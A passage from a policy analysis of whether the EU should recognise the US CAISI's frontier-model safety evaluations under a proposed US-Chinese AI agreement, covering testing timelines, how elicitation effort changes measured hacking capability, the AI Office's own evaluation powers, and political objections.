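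The model is over the AI Act's threshold, so the extra duties apply in Europe. The company has signed the Code of Practice, so it must also assess harmful manipulation, which CAISI did not test. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. In this example, a separate test for manipulation takes only five.

| | Without recognition | With recognition |
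|---|---|---|
| Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Outside evaluators test again | The AI Office accepts CAISI's results if it can check the methods |
| Harmful manipulation | The company must assess it | The same |
| Safety report to the AI Office before sale | Required | Required, with CAISI's results attached |
| Total testing time, one round after the other | 50 business days | 35 business days |
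| Total testing time, both rounds at once | 30 business days | 30 business days |
| Recall if the model later proves dangerous | Possible | Possible |

Recognition saves the company three weeks if it waits for CAISI to finish before it approaches European evaluators, and no time if it runs both rounds at the same time. Recognition would still save money and the time of expert staff, who are scarce. Many models could be in this position. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that put about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and only three above 10²⁶.

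The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks when CAISI tested it with ordinary settings, and 25 when European evaluators gave it better tools. If the text failed any model that solved 20 or more, this one would pass in the United States and fail in Europe, even though both counts could be accurate. The network's guidance says that evaluators should always grade answers in the same way but may need different prompts or settings to find out what a model can do.

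A recognition clause would therefore need to specify the testing conditions as well as the pass mark. The EU should also keep its power to run its own evaluations. According to the unofficial copy of the AI Act on Springlex, the EU may do so when a developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. If the clause removed that power, the AI Office would have to accept CAISI's count of 12 tasks even after European evaluators had counted 25.

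### Objections that no clause can answer

Some Europeans would object to the rules because the United States and China wrote them, and no clause could change that. A seat in the revising body would give the EU influence over later versions, but people who believe Europeans should live only under rules made by bodies they elect would still have reason to vote against joining. So would members of the European Parliament who oppose new agreements with China while it supports Russia's war effort. A clause on human rights might win over a few of these members, but China would be unlikely to sign a strong one, and a weak one could seem worse than having no clause at all.

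Europe would still depend on the founders' chips and models. The agreement could promise members access to them, as some governments want. But Washington would almost certainly keep an exception for national security, which is the reason Trump gave for restricting Anthropic's models in June.

A clause also cannot stop a founder from leaving. A party to the Council of Europe convention can withdraw with a little over three months' notice. A US-Chinese text could require two years' notice, which would give the EU time to prepare, but a government that had decided to leave might stop sending incident notices on the first day of that period.
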